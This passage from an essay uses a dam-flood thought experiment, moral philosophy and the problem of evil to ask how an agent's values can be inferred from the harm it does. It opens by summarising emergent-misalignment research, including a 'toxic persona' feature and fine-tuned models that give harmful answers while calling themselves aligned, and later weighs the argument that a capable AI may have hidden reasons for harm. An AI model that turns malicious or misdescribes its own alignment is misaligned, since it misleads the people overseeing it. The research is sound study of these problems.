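To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. From 2.1 million features they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, and then the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice.

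On this account, GPT-4o had already learned from human writing how villains talk, and the fine-tuning made it more likely to answer like one. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some models that Wang and colleagues trained.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four other models. Strengthening individual features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found many stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on this content reliably made models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the stories did not. This suggests that training a model to answer people as a villain would contributes more to misalignment than training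 it on stories about villains.

A rival explanation in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* is that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Erosion probably plays some part, but it can't be the full explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training also became broadly misaligned after Wang and colleagues trained it on bad advice. Before that, it scored only 7% on their measure of misalignment, mostly in a few narrow areas.

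*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct. If that is right, some malicious answers result partly from a loss of ability. This would fit Railton's suspicion that nobody can remove moral sensitivity from a mind without damaging its other abilities. If the model has instead switched characters and kept its abilities, the result fits Bostrom's thesis better.

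These experiments add some evidence to Armstrong's thought experiments about which minds are possible. A model trained on a vast amount of human moral writing began to voice malicious aims after training on a few thousand more examples, so Heylighen's prediction about how a model will complete a sentence holds only for some kinds of training. But a model can voice an aim without having it as a final value, just as an actor can play Caligula. The experiments also can't show whether a much more intelligent system would outgrow such aims, because they tested GPT-4o, which is not a superintelligence.

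The evidence on which minds are likely is mixed. Models gave malicious answers after training that nobody would describe as training in cruelty, so a developer could produce such a model by accident. But training on correct advice did not have this effect, and in one experiment 200 harmless examples reversed it. The spread from bad car advice to crime also suggests that helpfulness and decency are entangled in these models. That doesn't guarantee a good result, because pushing a model away from one can push it away from the other.

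It is also unclear whether the fine-tuned models have taken on a single villainous character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material, including insecure code, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. They tested how harmful the resulting models' answers were and asked the models to assess themselves. Some of the models that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, but others still identified themselves as aligned AI systems.

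## Judging the outcome, the act and the agent

When a model gives harmful advice but describes itself as aligned, observers have to decide how much to judge it by what it does and how much by what it says. People face the same choice when they judge one another and institutions. The choice is hard partly because a single death can prompt three separate verdicts: that the outcome was bad, that the act was wrong, and that the agent has bad values. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false.

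### Three verdicts

Suppose the operator at the dam checked the register, which listed the village as abandoned, and sent a man down to make sure. That evening 40 former residents came back for a reunion, and the flood drowned them. The outcome was terrible, but most people would say the operator did nothing wrong and cared about the right things.

Now suppose an operator who is fond of the villagers forgets to make the same check before he opens the gates at the end of a double shift. Nobody is hurt, because the villagers all happen to be at a wedding on high ground. One lapse when he is that tired doesn't show that he has bad values, but he still acted wrongly.

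A third man longs to drown the village but keeps the gates shut for 30 years because he fears prison. He has bad values, although he has harmed nobody. If he had to open the gates to save 10,000 people, he might do so with delight, and a consequentialist would have to say he did the right thing.

Even the judgment of an outcome can depend on how harm is defined. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts two accounts. On the causal account, a decision harms a person if it causes her harm. On the counterfactual account, it harms her only if she would have been better off without it. If the failing dam would have drowned the village along with everyone else, the operator caused 40 deaths but left the victims hardly any worse off than they would otherwise have been.

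Judgement of the act can depend on the victims' mental states as well as the agent's. Kupfer et al. (2026) note in *Mental states* that when people make moral judgements, they also consider whether the person affected consented. If the 40 had been engineers who volunteered to stay behind so that others could live, many people would judge the operator less harshly.

### Luck and expected consequences

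Two dam operators skip the same compulsory check and open their gates. The village below the first dam is empty because of a wedding, but 40 people drown below the second. The operators were equally careless, yet courts and neighbours would treat them very differently. Philosophers call this *moral luck*, a term that Bernard Williams introduced in 1976. Thomas Nagel explained why it is puzzling in his reply to Williams. Most people think it unfair to blame anyone for what they couldn't control, yet most people also blame the second operator more, even though neither operator controlled the date of the wedding.

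One answer is that the unlucky operator is accountable for more, including 40 deaths, but is not a worse person. That seems right about his values. The two men made the same choice with the same information, so an investigator should reach the same conclusion about how much each cared about human life.

Nagel thought luck also affects character, because nobody chooses the temperament they start with. An agent could therefore have bad values without being to blame for them. This matters to a court deciding on a punishment, but much less to someone deciding whether to leave the agent in charge of a dam.

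Luck also divides consequentialists. Suppose the operator put the chance that the dam would fail and kill 10,000 people at 5%. If he kept the gates shut, the expected number of deaths was

0.05 × 10,000 = 500,

against 40 if he opened them. He opened them, and engineers later found that the dam would have held. Judged by its actual consequences, the act was wrong, because 40 people died and it saved nobody. Judged by its expected consequences, it was right, provided he had no better option, such as a siren.

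The philosopher Frank Jackson defended the expected-consequences view in 1991 with the example of a doctor who can prescribe one of three drugs. The first will certainly bring partial relief. One of the other two would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe the first drug, although she knows that one of the others would do more good. Someone who judges acts by their actual consequences can reply that her choice is wrong but blameless. On either view, we can tell what the doctor cares about from how she chose given what she knew, not from how the patient fared.

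People find it hard to judge a choice in this way. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to evaluate medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but the operation killed 8% of patients. His doctor decided to operate. Students rated the decision lower when they read that the patient died than when they read that he lived, even though Baron and Hershey had told them to judge the thinking behind it. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. In 2023 Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 692 people and found a larger effect than the original, including among people who said outcomes should not count.

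A bad result is sometimes fair evidence of a bad decision, since it can suggest that the decision-maker ignored a warning. But the students knew the risk as well as the doctor did, so they learned nothing more about his judgement from the patient's death. The investigator at the dam doesn't know what the operator knew, so he or she will find it harder to tell fair evidence from bias.

### Whether the purpose of a system is what it does

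Outcomes deserve more attention when they keep recurring. The British management theorist Stafford Beer coined the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, often shortened to POSIWID. An earlier version was that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do.

Judging a system's purpose by its results is appealing largely because it is easy to state good aims without acting on them. If a ministry floods a valley every spring, drowns about 40 people, and publishes a report expressing regret but changes nothing, nobody should take the regret seriously after ten years. The systems theorist Donella Meadows wrote that purposes "are deduced from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals". Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting by assuming that somebody designed a system to produce exactly the results it does.

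Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in a 2025 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that a cancer hospital tries to cure everyone and often fails because cancer is hard to cure, yet the maxim implies that its purpose is to cure only two-thirds of its patients. The maxim also implies that the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, though the emissions are a side effect of moving people around, and that in nearly every war one army's purpose is to lose. He complained that people use the maxim mainly to accuse institutions of wanting their worst results.

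Many readers defended the maxim, and Alexander answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. One reader said Beer spent his career as a consultant listening to managers defend failing systems by restating their aims. On this reading, anyone who keeps a system going after learning what it does has tacitly accepted the results. Another reader said Beer meant only that an analyst should treat a system as a black box, recording what it does and ignoring what people say it is for. Alexander accepted this as a method for specialists, but thought that in ordinary life people have better evidence, such as who lobbied for a policy.

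His best reply is that claims about an institution's goal can be tested by what they predict. Suppose someone told the cancer hospital that its cure rate was about to rise to 70%, and offered to bring it back down to 66% by getting a good doctor to start drinking again. The hospital would throw that person out. We would expect this if the hospital wants to cure as many patients as it can, but not if it wants to cure two-thirds of them. An investigator can therefore learn more from how an institution responds when its options change than from its average results.

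This point also shows what is right in Beer's maxim. If the ministry learns each year that a £200 siren would save the village, and each year decides not to buy one, we can reasonably conclude that it gives the villagers' lives very little weight. That conclusion depends on the ministry knowing about the deaths and being able to prevent them cheaply, and neither condition is known to hold for an agent that has opened the gates once. Even the ministry's repeated decisions don't show that it wants the villagers dead, because a ministry that didn't care would behave in the same way.

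Institutions raise a further problem because the people in them want different things. In San Francisco, according to Alexander, some groups build shelters for homeless people while others fight to stop the police from forcing anyone into them. Each group does what it claims to do, but together they prolong homelessness, which neither wants. If the agent at the dam is a ministry, there may be no single answer to what "it" wanted.

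### Means and side effects

One of Alexander's readers, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested asking whether a system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad. She took this from the *doctrine of double effect*, a Catholic moral principle about acts with both good and bad effects. In her summary, such an act is permissible if it is not bad in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the good outweighs the harm, and the agent tries to minimise the harm. The agent may foresee the bad effect but not aim at it, even as a means.

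Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015). A general who bombs a military target may accept that civilians will die, or he may be relying on their deaths to demoralise the enemy. The attack and the number of deaths could be the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an observer can ask what the general would have done if no civilians had been near the target.

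The corresponding question in the dam case is whether the agent would have opened the gates if the village had been empty. Only the cruel agent would have kept them shut, because the others either had another purpose or already believed the village was empty. The test can therefore distinguish cruelty from the other three explanations, but it can't distinguish those three from one another.

A second question can do this: would the agent have warned the people living there if it had known about them and could have done so at a small loss to itself?

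| Explanation | Would it open the gates above an empty village? | Would it pay a little to warn people it knew were there? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | No | No |
| Indifference | Yes | No |
| Hidden good reason | Yes | Yes |
| Mistake | Yes | Depends on its values |

The table leaves out the tyrant who wanted to frighten the next valley into paying its taxes. His answers match the cruel agent's. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to ask what each would do if the taxes had already arrived. The tyrant would leave the gates shut, but the cruel agent would still open them.

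An agent can also describe its plan so narrowly that almost nothing counts as a means. The tyrant might say he didn't need the villagers to be dead, only for people in the next valley to believe they were. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about a bomber who kills civilians to break a country's morale. Few people find this excuse convincing, but defenders of double effect have had trouble explaining what is wrong with it.

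### Removing the victims from the model

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expressed the test mathematically. They represent a choice as an *influence diagram*, a network that links the agent's decisions to the resulting events, and those events to the value the agent puts on them. From the diagram they calculate the policy with the highest expected value for the agent, then delete some of the events and calculate it again. The agent intended the smallest set of foreseen events whose removal changes the best policy. Any other event it foresaw is a side effect.

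They apply this to the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can pull a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If each life is worth 1 to the agent, saving the five adds 5 and the man's death subtracts 1. The agent would still pull the switch if the man were removed, so his death is a side effect. It would have no reason to pull the switch if the five were removed, so saving them was intended.

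In a variant, the side track loops back to the main one, and only the man's body stops the trolley from reaching the five. The agent needs the trolley to hit him, so by this definition it intends the collision. But it doesn't intend his death, since the plan would still work if he survived. The tyrant could use the same reasoning to deny intending his victims' deaths. Still, the definition helps explain why people judge pulling the switch less acceptable in the loop case than in the original, although the numbers of dead and saved are the same.

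Observers don't know what an agent values, so in the model they start with a range of guesses, including a low probability that the agent wants anyone dead, and revise these after each act. The researchers tested the model on 100 people recruited online. Each read about a man called Hank who pulled the switch in 11 arrangements of the tracks, with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's own brother, in the path of the trolley. They said whether pulling the switch was permissible and whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track.

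In every arrangement, participants were more likely to think that Hank meant to save someone than that he meant to kill. They suspected an intention to kill most often when his choice killed at least as many people as it saved, or when it killed his brother. If Hank diverted the trolley from one stranger to two, people saw no obvious good reason for it and began to infer a bad one. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97. In its formula for whether an act is permissible, the agent's likely intention had a weight of 0.8 and the number of lives saved or lost only 0.2.

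The correlation is impressive, but the model had five adjustable settings. A version with three did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.95. Even so, close agreement with averages doesn't show that individuals reason this way.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, ask instead whether an agent would still have a reason to act if the result were going to happen anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

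In a simplified form, an agent that chose act *a* over act *b* intended the outcome *o* if

EU(*b*, with *o* guaranteed) ≥ EU(*a*),

where EU is the expected value of an act by the agent's own standards, and where *b* would have been worse than *a* without the guarantee. Suppose the indifferent agent values the electricity at 100 and the deaths at 0. Opening the gates is worth 100 to it. Keeping them shut is worth 0 even if the villagers are certain to die, so it didn't intend their deaths. Keeping them shut with the electricity guaranteed is worth 100, so it did intend to get the electricity. For a cruel agent that values the deaths at 100 and cares about nothing else, the results are the other way round.

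The full definition also covers an agent with several reasons. An operator might open the gates both for the electricity and for the pleasure of drowning people, when either reason would be enough. He would still open them if one of these outcomes were guaranteed whatever he did, but not if both were, so he intended both. The definition is harder to apply to a killer who wants to do the killing himself. He might still open the gates even if a landslide were certain to bury the village, so an investigator would have to treat "he killed them" as a separate outcome from "they died".

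Ward and colleagues deliberately limit their definition to what lawyers call *direct intent*, where the agent wants the result, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Indirect intent* also covers side effects that the agent knew were almost certain. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it may not want the passengers dead, but he has still murdered them. By that standard, the indifferent operator is a murderer too. The definition therefore identifies what an agent was aiming at, but it doesn't excuse an agent that aimed at something else and knew who would die.

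An observer can apply the definition without knowing what an agent values, if the agent always makes the best choice by its own standards and understands its situation correctly. The observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent's behaviour changes. Researchers trained a program to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the end, so it had not been aiming at the coin. A program trained with coins in many places changed its route.

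An experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, because its behaviour changed once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. The added words may also have made it put more weight on avoiding harm. The test assumes that fixing the outcome changes nothing else, but adding a sentence to a conversation usually changes other things too.

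Nobody can rerun the night at the dam with an empty village. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a partial substitute for automated systems: investigators generate scenarios similar to the one that occurred, check whether the system's behaviour in each points to an intention, and add more scenarios until the evidence is clear or they reach a set limit. This requires a runnable copy of the system, so for a human operator, investigators have to rely on what he did on other nights.

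### How people judge a harmful side effect

According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), courts in common-law countries have often left "intention" undefined and relied on jurors to share an understanding of it. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested that understanding by telling people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. The chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. He answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people asked, 82% said the chairman harmed it intentionally.

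Other people heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman cared just as little about the environment, but 77% said he did *not* help it intentionally. Many Labs 2, a large project that retested 28 psychological findings around the world, reproduced the result in 2018.

Knobe's chairman is in the same position as the indifferent operator. The environmental damage is a side effect on both formal definitions, yet most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. This doesn't strictly conflict with the definitions, because Ward and colleagues define what an agent acts *in order to* achieve, and people can call an effect intentional without thinking that anyone acted for its sake. Knobe concluded that people's moral views affect whether they call an act intentional. They may also be responding to the chairman's remark that he doesn't care, which is good evidence about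 his values. In either case, a jury's finding that the operator drowned the village intentionally would not show that he wanted anyone to drown.

### Whom people trust after a sacrifice

People also judge someone's character by his opinion of a sacrifice he had no part in. In 2016 Jim Everett and colleagues studied this with the footbridge problem, in which the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push a man into its path. Participants trusted a person who refused to push him more than one who would have, both in their ratings of trustworthiness and in a game played for money. The distrust was weaker when the person who endorsed the sacrifice said the decision had been very difficult. In a later study of about 23,000 people in 22 countries, political leaders lost trust when they endorsed harming some people for the greater good during the COVID-19 pandemic, but gained it when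 they said medicine should go wherever in the world it would do the most good.

Myers and Everett (2025) extended this work to AI in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, which reports four studies with 2,604 people in total. In the first study, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read two dilemmas. In one, the death was a means, as when a parent smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the group they are hiding with. In the other, it was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a crowded room to a room with one person in it. Participants gave their own view and then saw the advice of an adviser described as either a human or an AI.

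About 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice when the death was a side effect, but only 42% did when it was a means. They trusted AI advisers less than human ones, even when the advice was the same. Advisers who endorsed killing as a means also lost trust, partly because many participants disagreed with them. But after the researchers adjusted for disagreement, participants still had less trust in advisers who endorsed the sacrifice, in both kinds of dilemma.

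The second study, with 1,030 people, compared killing one person to save several with a milder demand of utilitarian ethics, such as giving to a distant charity rather than to a child at one's son's school. After the same adjustment, only endorsing the killing reduced trust in an adviser. The reduction was larger for humans than for AI, perhaps because participants expected an AI to give utilitarian advice anyway. In the last study, 377 people saw the answers of four unlabelled advisers. Nearly half picked the adviser who always endorsed the sacrifice as the most likely to be an AI.

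That study also tested whether people trust an adviser more for responding to the stakes. One adviser refused to let a man kill a colleague to save five others but approved when it would save about 1,000. Participants trusted this adviser less than one who refused both times, even after the researchers controlled for how much participants agreed with each adviser.

These results concern advice about invented cases, and distrust may be weaker in some settings. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants saw more capacity for moral agency in a competent-sounding chatbot that recommended a painful trade-off in a serious case. But people can think an adviser is capable of moral reasoning without wanting to rely on it.

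The distrust has some justification, because someone who approves of killing one person to save five might do so out of concern for the five or indifference to the one. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) finds the same ambiguity in simple choices about money. A person who divides a sum with a stranger may be generous, guilty, competitive or indifferent, and a single division rarely shows which. Observers infer the motive better when they watch many choices with varied payoffs. An agent that really had foreseen the dam's failure and hated opening the gates would have given observers only one choice to judge it by, of a kind that makes people trust an agent less.

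## Whether a good agent could do the same harm for hidden reasons

Of the four explanations for the flood, the hidden good reason is the hardest to rule out, because it also explains why nobody can find evidence for it. Philosophers of religion have argued about such explanations for centuries. The *problem of evil* is that if God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, it is hard to see why people and animals suffer so much. Philosophers usually treat it as an argument about whether God exists, but it is also an attempt to infer a powerful mind's values from its effects.

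### Four hypotheses about the source of the world

In Part XI of Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Philo says the cause of the universe could be perfectly good, perfectly malicious, both good and malicious with the two in conflict, or neither. He thinks a world that mixes pleasure with pain can't prove that its cause is purely good or purely malicious. He would expect nature to be less regular if two opposed powers were fighting over it. He concludes that the last possibility is by far the most probable, and that the source of things "has no more regard to good above ill than to heat above cold".

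Another speaker, Cleanthes, has already suggested that if God is good and wise but not all-powerful, he may have had to accept some evils to avoid worse ones, like the operator who drowns 40 people to save 10,000. Philo grants that this is possible, but not that we can infer it from the world: "The consistence is not absolutely denied, only the inference." Someone who already had solid grounds for believing in a good creator could keep that belief despite the world's misery, since he would know how little he understands. But someone who has to work out the creator's character from the world can't conclude that the creator is good, because he can reason only from what he knows.

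Philo blames most suffering on four features of the world that seem unnecessary to him. Pain drives animals to act, although a drop in pleasure might have worked as well. General laws govern everything, and God doesn't suspend them to prevent disasters. Creatures have barely enough ability to survive. And nature is poorly regulated, so crops get too little rain or too much. Philo adds that a few small changes to Caligula's brain in infancy might have made him like Trajan, an emperor Romans remembered as just. He grants that God may have had good reasons not to make them, but says we don't know what those reasons are.

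Philo compares the world to a house in which every room is dark, noisy or too hot. The architect proves that moving any one door or window would make things worse. Philo says a visitor would still blame him, because a skilled, well-meaning architect would have planned the whole house differently. Likewise, if the operator also designed the dam, it isn't enough for him to show that opening the gates was the best choice left that night.

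### Why indifference explains so much

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Draper explicitly compared a version of the fourth hypothesis with theism. His *hypothesis of indifference* is that no nonhuman person, kind or malicious, is responsible for the nature or condition of sentient creatures on earth. He asked which of the two makes the pattern of pain and pleasure we observe more probable.

Most pain and pleasure helps animals to survive and reproduce. Hunger hurts, and eating is pleasant. If nobody arranged the world for the good of its creatures, we would expect feelings to serve survival, as lungs and claws do. A good God would have a reason to spare animals pain even when it was useful, so the close fit between feeling and survival is more surprising if there is such a God. Some suffering, such as that of an animal burning to death with no chance of escape, doesn't help it survive at all.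 Draper concluded that

P(observed pain and pleasure | indifference) ÷ P(observed pain and pleasure | theism)

is much greater than 1. This ratio is a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Howard-Snyder (1994), in *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, went through Draper's arguments for the claim one by one and rejected them all. Even if Draper is right about the ratio, a person with strong independent grounds for believing in God could accept it and remain a believer.

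Carlsmith uses the cruelty of nature to explain an attitude he finds behind some fears about AI. He starts with Werner Herzog's film *Grizzly Man*, about Timothy Treadwell, who lived among wild bears until one ate him. Herzog accuses Treadwell of ignoring nature's "overwhelming indifference". Carlsmith adds examples from Yudkowsky, including wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive from the inside and old elephants that starve when their last teeth fall out. Yudkowsky also claims that beetles bred for small populations took to eating eggs and larvae, but Carlsmith didn't find that result when he checked the paper Yudkowsky cites.

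Carlsmith then offers an argument about what to assume before looking at any evidence. If someone shakes a box of sand, it probably won't form a sandcastle, because a sandcastle is a very particular arrangement. If goodness is also very particular, most things probably aren't good. But being actively bad is particular too, so the default guess is indifference. Carlsmith admits that this depends on what goodness is, since almost any arrangement of sand would qualify if goodness were only the absence of suffering. He also expects evidence to override such guesses quickly.

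On Carlsmith's reading, Yudkowsky thinks of intelligence as nature organised and amplified, so he expects a powerful AI to be as indifferent as nature unless something gives it human values. This step is weaker than the claim about nature, because engineers choose what an AI learns from instead of producing it at random, and their intentions are some evidence about the result. But the argument about the sand is useful when an agent's origin is unknown. It gives the investigator at the dam a reason to consider cruelty less likely than indifference before counting the deaths.

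### The hidden-reasons defence

William Rowe's 1979 version of the problem of evil is about a deer that dies slowly in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Rowe argues that no greater good seems to require its suffering, so probably none does. A good God would have prevented pointless suffering, so such a God probably doesn't exist.

Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that the first step fails. If God exists, he understands far more than people do, so we should expect that the goods for which he allows suffering will often be "beyond our ken". Wykstra compared people to an infant whose parents allow doctors to hurt it. The infant couldn't see the reason however good it was. He later called Rowe's step a "noseeum" inference, after a biting midge too small to see easily. Someone who looks into a tent and sees no elephant can conclude that there isn't one, but seeing no midges doesn't show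 that there are none.

Michael Bergmann has stated the underlying doubt more exactly. He holds that we have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know of are representative of all the possible ones. He says the same about the connections we know of between them, such as which evils a good requires. Philosophers call this position *sceptical theism*, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* uses the name in a way that leaves open whether God exists. The same reasoning can be used to defend any agent that knows more than its observers. The *hidden-reasons defence* is the claim that an agent that does harm has a good justification its observers cannot see.

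Suppose experts search for a good reason for opening the gates and find none. Their failure multiplies the odds that there was a good reason by

P(they find none | there was one) ÷ P(they find none | there wasn't one).

The bottom figure is the chance that the experts find no good reason when there wasn't one, which is 1 if they never imagine one. The top figure is the chance that they miss a good reason when there was one. If the operator was an ordinary engineer, the experts might find a real reason nine times out of ten. The top figure is then 0.1, so failing to find a reason cuts the odds that there was one to a tenth of what they were. If the agent sees far more than the experts do, they might find its reason only once in 20 times. The top figure is then 0.95, so failing to find a reason hardly changes the odds.

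This part of the defence is sound but quite limited. It shows that failing to find a justifying reason is weak evidence against the agent's goodness, but it gives no positive reason to think the agent was good. The deaths may be separate evidence against it if good agents seldom need to drown villages. William Alston went further and thought human knowledge so inadequate that the whole argument from evil fails. Wykstra originally claimed that suffering was no evidence for atheism, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later called that claim "reckless". By 1996 he accepted that suffering on its own is some evidence for atheism, but not enough to justify believing it.

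Draper's argument is harder for the defence to answer than Rowe's, because it compares how well two hypotheses predict what everyone can see, rather than starting from a failure to see God's reasons. Bergmann and Peter van Inwagen have replied that nobody knows how probable suffering would be if God existed, so nobody can calculate Draper's ratio. Perrine and Wykstra, in *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*, concede that the reply to Rowe may not work against Draper, and suggest that a moderate form of sceptical theism might. If the extreme form is right, and nobody can say how likely a good God would be to make this world, then the world's beauty and order are no evidence of his goodness either.

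### The dam in numbers

The same reasoning applies to the dam, here with invented numbers. Suppose the four explanations start out equally probable, and an investigator estimates how likely the flood would be under each. A cruel agent in control of the gates would very probably drown the village, so the estimate is 0.9. An indifferent agent would do so only if it wanted the electricity, so the estimate is 0.6. An agent that cared about the villagers would do so only in a rare emergency (0.3) or by a bad mistake (0.2).

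By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each explanation after the flood is its starting probability multiplied by its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products for all four explanations. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out. The likelihoods add up to 2.0, so the probability of cruelty is 0.9 ÷ 2.0, or 45%.

Suppose the agent is far more capable. It would almost never be wrong about whether people lived in the village, so the likelihood for a mistake falls to 0.02. It would also notice many dangers that human engineers miss, so the likelihood for a hidden reason rises to 0.6.

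| Explanation | Likelihood, ordinary agent | Probability after the flood | Likelihood, far more capable agent | Probability after the flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | 0.9 | 45% | 0.9 | 42% |
| Indifference | 0.6 | 30% | 0.6 | 28% |
| Hidden good reason | 0.3 | 15% | 0.6 | 28% |
| Mistake | 0.2 | 10% | 0.02 | 1% |

On these figures, a highly capable agent is very unlikely to have caused the harm by mistake, and it is nearly twice as likely as a less capable one to have a hidden reason. But the probability that it has either excuse rises only from 25% to about 29%. Learning that the agent is brilliant therefore barely changes the chance that it has an excuse, although it greatly changes which excuse is likely.

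The likelihood of 0.6 for a hidden reason is the most questionable figure. A capable agent knows more, so it is more likely to have seen a danger that others missed. But it also has more options, so it rarely needs to drown anyone. It could have sounded a siren, strengthened the dam or, like Philo's architect, built it better. If the agent's options matter more than its knowledge, the likelihood might be 0.1 instead. The probability of cruelty is then 56%, of indifference 37% and of a hidden reason 6%. This is why the problem of evil is so hard for believers in an all-powerful God, and why Cleanthes gave up the claim that God can do anything.

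The starting probabilities matter as much as the likelihoods. An investigator persuaded by the argument about the sand might give cruelty a starting probability of only 5% and divide the rest equally. For the ordinary agent, indifference would then be the most probable explanation at 48%, with cruelty at 11%. Someone who trusted the more capable agent might start with a hidden reason at 70% and the other three explanations at 10% each. After the flood, that person's confidence in a hidden reason would rise slightly, to 73%. This person resembles Philo's believer, who is surprised by the misery of the world but keeps his faith. Whether this confidence is reasonable depends on the grounds for the initial 70%.

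### What else the defence would excuse

Critics of sceptical theism say it would excuse anything. The legal scholar John Danaher illustrates the complaint in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) with a walker who finds a small child tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. Obviously the walker should free the child and call an ambulance. But if he thinks God has good but hidden reasons for allowing such suffering, he seems unable to tell whether a rescue would prevent some greater good. Scott Sehon concluded that such a believer should be morally paralysed and should also stop judging what other people do. Erik Wielenberg added that God might have hidden reasons for lying, in which case believers can't rely on what they think God has told them.

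A defender can answer that unseen consequences are as likely to favour rescuing the child as to count against it, so they cancel out and the walker should act on what he can see. This seems right about most ordinary choices, which also have consequences that nobody can foresee. It is less convincing when a well-informed agent has already made the choice, because its decision is some evidence about consequences that others can't see.

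Suppose a watchman at the dam sees the far more capable agent opening the gates and can press a button to stop it. Going by the table, he thinks there is a 28% chance that it has foreseen a disaster that would kill 10,000 people. If he presses the button, the expected number of deaths from that disaster is

0.28 × 10,000 = 2,800,

compared with 40 deaths if he does nothing. The hidden-reasons defence has now gone beyond paralysing the watchman and given him an argument for letting the village drown. The same argument would have applied to any village of fewer than 2,800 people. If the village were larger, the agent's supporters could simply imagine a larger disaster, since nobody can see the hidden good and so nobody can say how big it is.

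The watchman should be suspicious of this calculation because it counts only hidden goods. He also thinks there is a 42% chance that the agent is cruel. If a cruel agent would drown another 10,000 people unless someone stopped it now, doing nothing would lead to 4,200 expected deaths. Once he includes hidden evils, the calculation no longer supports leaving the agent alone, because its result depends on which unseen disasters he thought to include.

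If the agent had time to explain itself and didn't, that also makes a hidden good reason less likely. Rowe pointed out that good parents who must let a child suffer for reasons the child can't understand will stay and comfort the child. Similarly, a good agent that foresaw the dam's failure would know how its action was going to look, and would normally show someone the crack. A defender can always suppose that the agent had a hidden reason for keeping quiet too, but each extra supposition makes the explanation less probable.

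### The evil god

Law (2010), in *The evil-god challenge*, asks theists to explain why belief in an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good god is significantly more reasonable than belief in an equally powerful and knowing god who is perfectly evil. Most people dismiss the evil god at once because the world contains too much love, health and laughter for such a god to have created it. Law asks why the suffering in the world doesn't count against the good god in the same way. Edward Madden and Peter Hare discussed a similar idea in 1968, as did Steven Cahn in his 1976 paper "Cacodaemony".

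A believer in an evil god could defend him with arguments that mirror the theist's. The believer could say that the evil god lets people love one another because otherwise they couldn't grieve, and gives them freedom because cruelty they choose is worse than cruelty they can't help. When nobody can see how some happiness makes the world worse, the believer can say that the evil god's reasons are beyond our understanding. In *The evil-god challenge*, Collins extends this strategy to further defences of theism and argues that a believer in the evil god can parody all of them, including sceptical theism.

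Hendricks (2018), in *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge*, replies that Law's argument needs the premise that belief in the evil god is unreasonable. Law supports this premise by pointing to all the good in the world. Hendricks argues that this good doesn't disprove an evil god, so Law hasn't supported his premise and nothing follows about the good god.

This blocks Law's argument, but it also concedes that we can't judge a god by its effects. If suffering isn't evidence against a good god, and happiness isn't evidence against an evil one, the world doesn't help us choose between them. Theists who accept this need independent grounds for believing that God is good, as Philo's believer does. They might argue that a perfect being must be good, or that God has revealed himself, though Wielenberg's worry that God might lie would apply to revelation.

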